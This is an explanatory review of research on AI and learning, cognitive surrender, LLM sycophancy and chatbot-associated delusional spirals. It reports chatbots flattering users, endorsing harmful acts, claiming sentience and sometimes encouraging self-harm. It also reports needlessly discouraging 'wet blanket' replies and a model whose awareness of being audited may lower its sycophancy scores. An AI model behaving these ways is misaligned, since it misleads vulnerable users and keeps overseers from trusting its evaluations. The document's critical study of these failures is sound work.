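The evidence that people give up more easily is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In Experiment 2, the better-controlled of the two fraction experiments, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance (p = 0.24). The reading experiment supports the claim, but it was the smallest of the three.

At the end of experiment 2, participants in the AI group reported how they had used the model. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems, while the 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the model, so this difference does not show that asking for answers lowered their scores. The remaining 12%, who reported not using the AI at all, solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group. The AI cannot explain their higher score, so they must have differed from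 the others in ability or diligence. The pretest showed no significant difference between the groups, but it consisted of only three easy problems and could have missed one.

The experiments more likely captured missed practice and a reduced willingness to make an effort than forgetting, since adults do not forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They tested people immediately after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months of use.

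### Students, programmers and doctors

School learning is a better test of lost practice because the students are meeting the material for the first time. In a 2025 trial summarized by Fan, Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the later exam, which they took unaided. Barcaui's randomized trial with 120 Brazilian undergraduates included a surprise test 45 days later, on which students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points below those who had studied in the usual way.

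In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Half were given an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. All had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them.

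The researchers watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant. Average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39% for the three patterns in which people left most of the thinking to the AI, and from 65% to 86% for the three in which they asked for explanations or worked to understand the generated code. These averages are at best suggestive, because there were only about 26 people across the six patterns and they chose for themselves how to use the assistant. They were also told to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged them to delegate.

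The logic puzzle study gives weaker evidence of harm than its summary might suggest. Solving speed, in correct objects per minute, rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group that lost many points for each request, and 1.32 in the group that lost few. That ordering fits the theory, but the difference between the group without help and the group that lost few points passed only a lenient statistical test, and final accuracy was the same in all three groups. In a further analysis, people who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help tended to improve more. Once the researchers accounted for that, the number of requests made no difference.

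An MIT study by Kosmyna and colleagues, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), attracted far more attention. It recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without any aid, and found the weakest connectivity between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. Only 18 people took part in the last session, in which writers switched from ChatGPT to no aid, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues list it among studies limited by small samples. A more basic objection is that brain activity is expected to be lower during an easier task, so the result does not show that the brain has lost anything.

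Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret but covers longer periods. Rismanchian and colleagues, whose work Walker and colleagues describe, analyzed an online mathematics platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. Text problems are easier to enter into a chatbot than graph problems. After the release, students spent less time practicing text problems than graph problems and did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. The difference between problem types makes a general decline, such as one following the pandemic, a less likely explanation.

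Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not observe AI use directly, so he or she looked for likely signs of it, such as more problems solved on the first attempt and fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed more of these signs gained slightly less skill. An increase of one standard deviation in the signs was associated with a reduction in rating gain equal to about 6% of the average gain. The association was smaller and not statistically significant for users who also took part in elite contests that prohibit AI. These users may use AI to practice more rather than less, but this kind of study cannot establish that.

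Established experts may lose skills too. In a 2025 study that Yao cites, doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in colonoscopies done without AI after hospitals introduced AI assistance. The study was observational, and the AI was an image-analysis system, not an LLM. Yao also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, in which senior lawyers who had worked with AI later outperformed the control group when working without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but their scores were more often either good or poor.

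### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading to a calculator, where the person still decides what to calculate and whether the result makes sense. Across three experiments, they gave 1,372 people questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

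Participants could consult a GPT-4o assistant as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and a tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, people without AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access to the assistant answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% in the group without AI. Confidence did not fall significantly among those who received more wrong answers.

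Participants consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the questions, and when it was wrong they followed it about 80% of the time. That figure overstates how often they accepted its answers unquestioningly, because some would have made the same mistake alone. The wrong answer was the intuitive one, and more than half of the answers from people without AI were wrong. The drop of about 15 points is a better measure of the harm because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

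Deferring is not always a mistake, and Shaw and Nave say so: when a system is more accurate than the person, following it may be the best policy. Their own numbers illustrate this. If the assistant is right with probability a, and people behave as they did in the first experiment, their expected accuracy is

0.710a + 0.315(1 − a)

This exceeds the 0.458 that people managed alone whenever a is greater than about 0.36. An assistant that was wrong half the time would still have raised average accuracy to about 51%. However, the questions were chosen to mislead people, so the threshold would be much higher in a field where users are usually right. Errors also harm particular people, and a small gain in average accuracy does not help a patient who follows one dangerous piece of advice.

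A sensible user would therefore defer less to the system and check it more where it is less reliable. The experiments suggest that people do this only to some extent. In the first, they rejected 20% of wrong answers and 7% of correct ones. People who said they trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. In the second, a 30-second limit per question lowered accuracy, but people were still much more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

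### Trials in which AI helped learning

Other trials, some using the same models, found that AI improved learning. Bastani and colleagues gave another group of students GPT-4 with instructions to offer hints instead of solutions. These students did 127% better in practice than the control group and showed no detectable loss on the exam. In an experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* found gains of 17% in mathematics with ChatGPT's help, compared with about 2% without help. Gains with help written by human tutors were not significantly different from those with ChatGPT's.

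Even an ordinary chatbot can help students learn. In a 2026 trial with 211 college students, summarized by Fan, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Students who had asked for explanations benefited most. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their advantage once they could no longer use it. However, in this comparison, as in those of Liu and colleagues and of Shen and Tamkin, people chose for themselves how to use the assistant rather than being assigned.

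Walker and colleagues found 52 studies able to establish cause and effect among the 1,686 papers in their repository. Of the 868 papers added since the previous edition, 201 used a randomized or similar design, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard. They conclude that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than to produce work, but that neither use consistently improves learning. Several tutoring tools did no better than ordinary reading material or online exercises. In the new studies, the longest follow-ups that found lasting gains came about a week later. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, written for Education Week, Schwartz (2026) reported that almost all of the findings came with caveats.

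The economist David Deming is more optimistic. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) tallies 75 studies, of which 49 were broadly positive, 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. Deming argues that researchers are not hiding bad results, because the share of positive findings was nearly the same in studies whose plans were made public in advance (9 of 14, or 64%) as it was overall (65%). Fourteen studies are too few to settle this, since a rough 95% interval around the 64% runs from 39% to 89%. The tally also weights small and large trials equally, and combines trials that compared AI with good teaching and trials that compared it with very little.

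Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are no more reliable. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education. All 39 came out in favor of AI, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Sawchuk (2026) reaches the same conclusion about meta-analyses in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*. Any that counted better work done with AI as learning made the error that Fan warns about. For now, individual trials are a better guide, and they support the narrower conclusion that answers on demand can reduce what students learn, while hints or explanations often avoid this loss.

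### Tutors that withhold answers

OpenAI's Study Mode for ChatGPT, Google's Guided Learning for Gemini and Anthropic's Learning Mode for Claude are based on this idea. They ask guiding questions and support the student's own reasoning. Deming cites a randomized trial in Sierra Leone in which Guided Learning produced large gains in mathematics compared with ordinary instruction. This is encouraging for schools with few resources, but the trial does not show how the tool would compare with a well-staffed classroom.

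Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system, and that students get around the restrictions when an unrestricted chatbot is available. Too little guidance can also leave beginners stuck. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which the odds of revising their work were almost three times as high for those given direct advice on it as for those given only prompts to reflect. Combining the two worked best.

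### Feedback on one's own AI use

Maier and colleagues tried to change users' choices without restricting the model. In their September 2026 experiment, 704 people practiced fractions and then took a test without AI. A control group practiced without AI, while everyone else had an assistant that offered guidance by default and a full solution on request. Between exercises, some participants saw messages about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning, with a prompt to reflect on their understanding. Others earned points for independence: 10 for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had used an intermediate result and 1 if they had requested the whole answer. Another group got both the messages and the points.

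The messages multiplied the odds of requesting a full answer by 0.47 and the odds of success on the test by 1.51. The change in percentage points depends on the starting level. For example, a 50% rate of requesting full answers would fall to about 32%, and a 70% success rate on the test would rise to about 78%. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome. The result supports telling people what they are giving up, but it comes from one short session, and people may learn to ignore such messages as they ignore other notifications.

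Money and feedback together helped people catch wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and their accuracy on those questions rose from 31% to 46%. Because this group received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which of them worked. Feedback is the more plausible cause, since it revealed that the assistant made mistakes, but it is harder to provide outside a laboratory. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract, for example, may not find out for years whether the answer was right.

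### School bans and exams without AI

In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. The case for a ban is strongest for young children. Liu and colleagues note that fractions and reading are prerequisites for algebra and critical reasoning, so a child who skips them loses more than an adult who forgets them.

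Deming objects that bans without realistic enforcement put honest students at a disadvantage. In a course at Brown University that prohibited AI, students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm. The professor then gave the final in person under supervision, and the average fell to 49%. The two exams may have differed in difficulty, but a gap that large suggests students had used AI on the midterm despite the ban. A ban also rules out the AI tutoring that helped students in some of the trials.

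Supervised exams can protect learning even if teachers don't control what students do at home. An MIT committee on AI in teaching, which Yao cites, suggests that courses allow unrestricted AI use on assignments if their main assessment prohibits it. Students then have a reason to practice, and teachers can see what they are able to do alone. However, a student who has let a chatbot do the exercises all semester may not discover until the exam that they can't do the work themselves.

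## Models that agree too much

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, takes at least three forms. A model may agree with a false claim, for instance that Nice is the capital of France. It may drop a correct answer because the user asks "are you sure?" Or it may approve of the user's conduct, telling someone who treated a friend badly that the friend is overreacting.

A tester with an answer key can detect when a model agrees with a false claim or abandons a correct answer when challenged. It is harder to detect when a model validates a user's conduct, because questions about conduct often have no agreed answer and because a model can validate users while contradicting them. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the model rejects the user's statement but validates what the user did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues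 (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy.

### How agreement gets into a model

Excessive agreement starts with the people who rate answers during post-training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing rating data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. An LLM trained to earn raters' approval therefore learns to agree, and users who like being agreed with come back and rate it highly. If the company also trains on those users' ratings, the next model may agree even more.

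Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has this effect. In an idealized version of RLHF, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here π₀ is the model before this training, r is the reward, β is the strength of the optimization, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. Training changes the rate of agreement by

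Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the original model's answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeable answers carry, on average, a larger weight e^(βr) than corrections.

Suppose the original model agrees with the false belief in 30% of its answers, and raters prefer an agreeable answer to a correction 60% of the time. In the most common type of reward model, the difference in reward is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If this difference is the same between every agreeable answer and every correction, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The rate of agreement rises to 39% at β = 1 and to 59% at β = 3, even though the raters' preference stays at 60%.

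If the original model agrees with the false belief 1% of the time, the same training at β = 3 raises that rate to only about 3%. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the original model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects the user. Under strong optimization, a few agreeable answers with extremely high rewards can also raise the rate, even if corrections score better on average.

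Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and changed the model's behavior in every configuration they tested. Earlier evidence was mostly observational and could not separate the effect of the reward from that of the optimization.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it is unclear how much the ratings contributed because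 the update combined several changes.

The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and trusted the users' reaction over theirs. It had relied on user approval both to train the update and to decide whether to release it, so the user trial was unlikely to catch an error that the training had introduced.

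OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a mistake lasting a few days reached many people. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioral problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

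### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. Their measure is the action endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = approving answers / (approving answers + disapproving answers)

The study counts only answers that explicitly approve or disapprove. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), its labels for neutral or implicitly approving answers were unreliable when checked against human ones, so the team left those answers out. This removed most of the data. For the median model, 885 answers to the 3,027 requests for personal advice remained. The preprint reports the same pattern when the team counted the excluded answers in various ways.

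On these requests, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than human advisers, who endorsed it 39% of the time. The 48% seems to mean percentage points, because the study's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. The average model would then have endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time. The study's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, is easy to misread as a relative increase, which would imply a rate of only 58%.

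The researchers wanted a clearer standard of wrongdoing, so they used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was at fault. The top comment on each post blamed the writer, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of the posts. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case from the study in which someone had hung trash on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o's reply praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

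The human rate in this test is 0% because the team selected only posts whose writers the forum had blamed. A model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score. The models also had to choose between two verdicts instead of writing advice, so the 51% does not describe the responses users would normally read. The human verdicts come from an English-language forum that probably reflects American norms. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with judgments from paid online raters, so the forum's quirks are less likely to explain the finding, but people elsewhere might still disagree with these judgments.

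The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or copying a supervisor's signature onto unapproved work. When the models took an explicit position on an act, they endorsed it 47% of the time.

The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 on GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models with public weights. They used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the withdrawn update did not inflate the results. Companies have released several generations of models since then, so the percentages may not reflect current rates.

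### What agreement does to people

The preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The journal version, published in *Science* in March 2026, added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants. In the experiments with written scenarios, participants imagined being the person at fault in a forum post and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the live chat experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

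| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Written scenarios, reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who received approval with people who received disapproval. Without a neutral group, nobody can tell how much of the gap each caused. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral group because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. That is a fair reason, but the problem remains. In the live chat, the researchers also did not know who had been right in the participants' real conflicts, so some of those who became surer of themselves may have had good reason to be.

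Participants rated their willingness to repair through statements such as "I should apologize for what happened", right after reading the reply or finishing the chat. The closest measure of actual behavior was a message they wrote to the other person. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Nobody checked whether the people in the live chat later apologized to anyone.

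A friendly tone made no significant difference to these judgments. Participants who believed an AI had written a reply trusted it less than those who believed a human had, but it influenced them just as much. Labelling replies as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

Participants still preferred the model that agreed with them. They rated its answers 9–15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to use it again. This fits the feedback loop between approval and training, though a stated intention to return is weaker evidence than actual use. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which people instead found systems less trustworthy if they rarely challenged mistaken premises. The results may differ because people dislike flattery only when they notice it. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the agreeing model as "objective"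 or "fair".

### Benchmarks and company scores in 2026

Tests of whether a model gives in to users usually report a flip rate, the share of answers it changes after the user objects. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) addresses this measure's failure to distinguish corrected errors from new ones. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right, and each changes 20 answers when the user asks "are you sure?", a flip rate of 20%. One corrects 15 errors and spoils 5 right answers, so it ends with 90 right. The other spoils 20 right answers and ends with 60.

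*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) examines how results also depend on the kind of question and on how hard the user pushes. In BrokenMath, a benchmark presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, models are asked to prove plausible but false theorems adapted from competition problems. The best model in its published evaluation went along with the false claim 29% of the time. That rate is weak evidence of how the same model would respond to a man who wants to hear that his wife is being unreasonable.

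Anthropic scores its models with the auditing tool Petri. Each score combines how often a behavior occurs with how severe it is, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 scored about the same on sycophancy as earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, and noticeably better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. But Anthropic's own expert testers found that Opus 4.7 tended to agree when users pushed back.

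Google has said that Gemini 3 is less sycophantic than its earlier models. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly on Anthropic's test, but this does not contradict Google's claim, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still trail its rivals. Anthropic also designed the comparison and had a commercial interest in the result.

Newer models may also recognize when they are being audited. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (November 2026), cheema examined Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did little to estimate how this awareness changed the model's behavior. If a model flatters people less when it recognizes a test, its sycophancy score will be too low.

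### Training and instructions against sycophancy

One remedy is to train models on corrected examples. In 2023, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated conversations in which users stated incorrect views and the model disagreed. Further training on these examples reduced sycophancy on new prompts and did not harm general performance. The method takes little extra training, but it needs claims known to be false, and quarrels between friends rarely have a known correct answer.

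Shapira and colleagues instead propose changing the reward by subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop RLHF from increasing sycophancy. They prove that the resulting model stays as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty does not remove sycophancy that the model already had. Developers must also apply it only to prompts where the user is wrong, since a penalty on all agreement would penalize the model for confirming true statements.

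Instructions are much quicker to change than training, so OpenAI used them first in April 2025. Users can also reduce sycophancy in some settings by phrasing a claim as a question or having the model commit to a position before challenging it, according to Malmqvist's 2025 review of causes and remedies. But instructions can make a model indiscriminately critical. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, the flattering and critical chatbots were both GPT-4o, and the critical one's instructions made it condemn people whether or not they had done anything wrong.

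### Warmth at the cost of accuracy

Companies want chatbots to sound friendly, and training for friendliness can make them less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers, then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

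| What the user's message contained | Additional errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The paper's abstract gives an increase in error rates of 10 to 30 points, well above the average of 7.4 for plain questions. Even 7.4 points is large, since the original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

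To check that the warm style was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one scored lower on knowledge, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. Instructing models to be warm, instead of training them to be, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

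This result is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly tone made no difference. They kept the verdict fixed and varied the tone to measure its effect on readers, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues measured how training a model for tone affects its verdict. Ibrahim and colleagues used no new human ratings in that training, which suggests that raters are not the only source of sycophancy. People often soften the truth to be kind, and a model may learn to do both together from human writing.

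The size of the effect in commercial products is uncertain. It could be smaller than in the study, because companies use more elaborate training and users may rarely disclose something personal while asking a factual question. It could also be larger, because the study trained models on ordinary conversations, and makers of companion apps may use much more emotional material. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. They did not test either idea.

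### Needless contradiction

A developer who penalizes agreement may get a model that argues with users who are right. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its term for answers that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Such answers poorly serve a person with a sound business plan or a justified complaint, who may go back to a chatbot that flatters.

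Stubbornness on factual questions is a related fault. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that remedies for sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its answer for good reason. A model that never changed an answer would have a flip rate of zero, but it would also keep every error users pointed out. Some newer tests account for this. SycoBench-600 (Sinha, 2026) measures both sycophancy and "correction selectivity", which is whether a model accepts the corrections it should and resists the others. Tests of personal advice similarly need forum posts in which the writer was right as well as posts in which the writer was wrong.

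## False beliefs and delusions in long conversations

A chatbot that agrees too readily may do little harm in a single reply, but over hundreds of messages it can help turn a user's passing idea into a conviction that leads them to lose a job or a marriage, or to suffer worse harm.

### How a conversation feeds a belief

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he may have found a way to travel faster than light. The chatbot calls the idea promising, gives it a name and offers an equation. By the time he asks about the equation, the conversation contains a named theory, some mathematics and praise for him. An LLM's next words depend on all the text before them, including its own, so earlier praise makes further praise more likely. The man may take each reply as a fresh opinion, even though it largely continues the last one.

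A chatbot that always agrees can mislead even a careful person. If he starts out 10% sure of his theory, the odds are 1 to 9. Agreement from a friend who agrees with 90% of true ideas and 60% of false ones is weak evidence, and should multiply those odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If ten such friends agreed independently, the odds would rise to about 6.4 to 1, or 86%. A chatbot that agrees with everything provides no evidence, so after ten replies he should still be 10% sure. If he counts those replies as he would count the friends' agreement, he will become fairly confident of a theory nobody has checked.

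*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use LLMs, describes a similar hypothesis called the "amplification spiral". According to this hypothesis, the chatbot adopts the user's wording, tailors its replies to the user and agrees with them, which helps build a delusion rather than just leaving it uncorrected.

Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

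### Why "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis

The DSM, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. Someone who drops a physics theory once a physicist explains the error was mistaken but not deluded. Psychosis is a broader condition in which delusions occur alongside symptoms such as hallucinations and disorganized thought and speech.

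"AI psychosis" is a media label, as Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) explains. One objection is that most reported cases involve delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis, so *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) mentions "AI-associated delusions" as an alternative. Another is that the label covers several different things. The psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors distinguish four roles for the chatbot: it can trigger a delusion (catalyst), strengthen an existing one (amplifier), help develop it (co-author) or be its subject (object).

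### Chat logs from people who came to harm

In March 2026, Jared Moore of Stanford University and colleagues published *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families reported it. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Nine of the logs included pseudoscientific theories, and nine included discussions of AI sentience.

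The team defined 28 codes for classifying what users and chatbots wrote, and used Gemini 3 Flash to apply them. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. One chatbot told a user that an idea was "the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". When a message from a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. People who are already absorbed may be more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep writing, so this does not show that romance prolongs conversations.

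The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, which they did in 69 messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. For violent thoughts toward others, the paper's chart shows encouragement in a third of cases, but its text gives 17%.

The automated labels are only moderately reliable. Gemini's agreement with the majority of human raters, corrected for chance, was 0.566 (kappa), close to the raters' agreement with each other (0.613). Kappa was just 0.08 for the code that marks whether the chatbot misrepresented its abilities. Two researchers read all 133 messages that Gemini had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. They did the same for the messages flagged as suicidal, but did not check the hundreds of thousands of other labels, so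 the percentages for delusions and sentience are rough.

The researchers recruited people who had come to harm, many of them through a support group, so the study cannot show how common such conversations are, even if every label is correct. The logs also cannot establish cause, because the study had no comparison group of people who chatted as much and stayed well. Flattery or talk of sentience may be frequent in those people's logs too.

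### Replaying the conversations to newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on excerpts from 18 of these users' conversations. Each model received up to 20 messages and wrote the next reply, which GPT-5.1 checked for behaviors linked to delusions. The delusional behaviors in the table include endorsing a delusion and claiming sentience, and the relational ones include expressing romantic affection.

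| Replies from | Delusional behaviors | Relational behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

The first row overstates the progress. The team chose excerpts because the original replies were bad, so even GPT-4o, which wrote most of those replies, did much better on a second try. GPT-5.4 still showed over two-thirds fewer delusional behaviors than GPT-4o did on that second try. Newer or larger models were not always better, and a model that avoids one fault can still have another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed delusions but discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the replies where it should have.

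Longer conversation histories led to worse behavior. With another 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviors by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often the earlier replies had shown them, so the chatbot's own replies don't fully explain the increase.

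In the replays, each new excerpt continued with the original chatbot's reply rather than the new model's, so the test cannot show whether a better answer early on would have stopped the spiral. The judge is another weakness, because the human agreement figures the paper cites come from the March study, which used a different model for labeling.

Models also fail on single messages. A team of psychiatrists wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and compared ChatGPT's replies to them with its replies to 79 ordinary statements, according to The Washington Times (2026). JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions of ChatGPT tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to the psychotic statements, though GPT-5 did better than the free version.

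### How often it happens in ordinary use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for warning signs in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team defined three ways in which a conversation could lead people away from reality or from their own values:

- Distortion of beliefs: the model could lead the user to a false picture of the world, for example by confirming a government plot.
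- Distortion of value judgments: the user leaves moral questions to the model, such as whether he is a good person.
- Distortion of actions: the user hands over decisions or acts that should express his own values, for example by sending love messages that the model wrote word for word.

A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. The other two severe risks were rarer. The risk of distorted beliefs arose most often through flattering confirmation of what the user already believed, and next most often through false precision about things nobody could know. Outright invention was less common. Most of the patterns the team identified became more severe as the conversation went on.

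These figures measure potential harm, because the researchers saw only the conversations and usually could not tell what users went on to believe or do. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user's beliefs had actually been distorted, such as the user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

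However, an automated judge produced the counts, and its errors could also make them too high. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure treats "severe" and "moderate" as a match. Because severe ratings are so rare, even a few such errors could distort their count. The severe level also includes fabricated information, so its count does not measure delusions alone.

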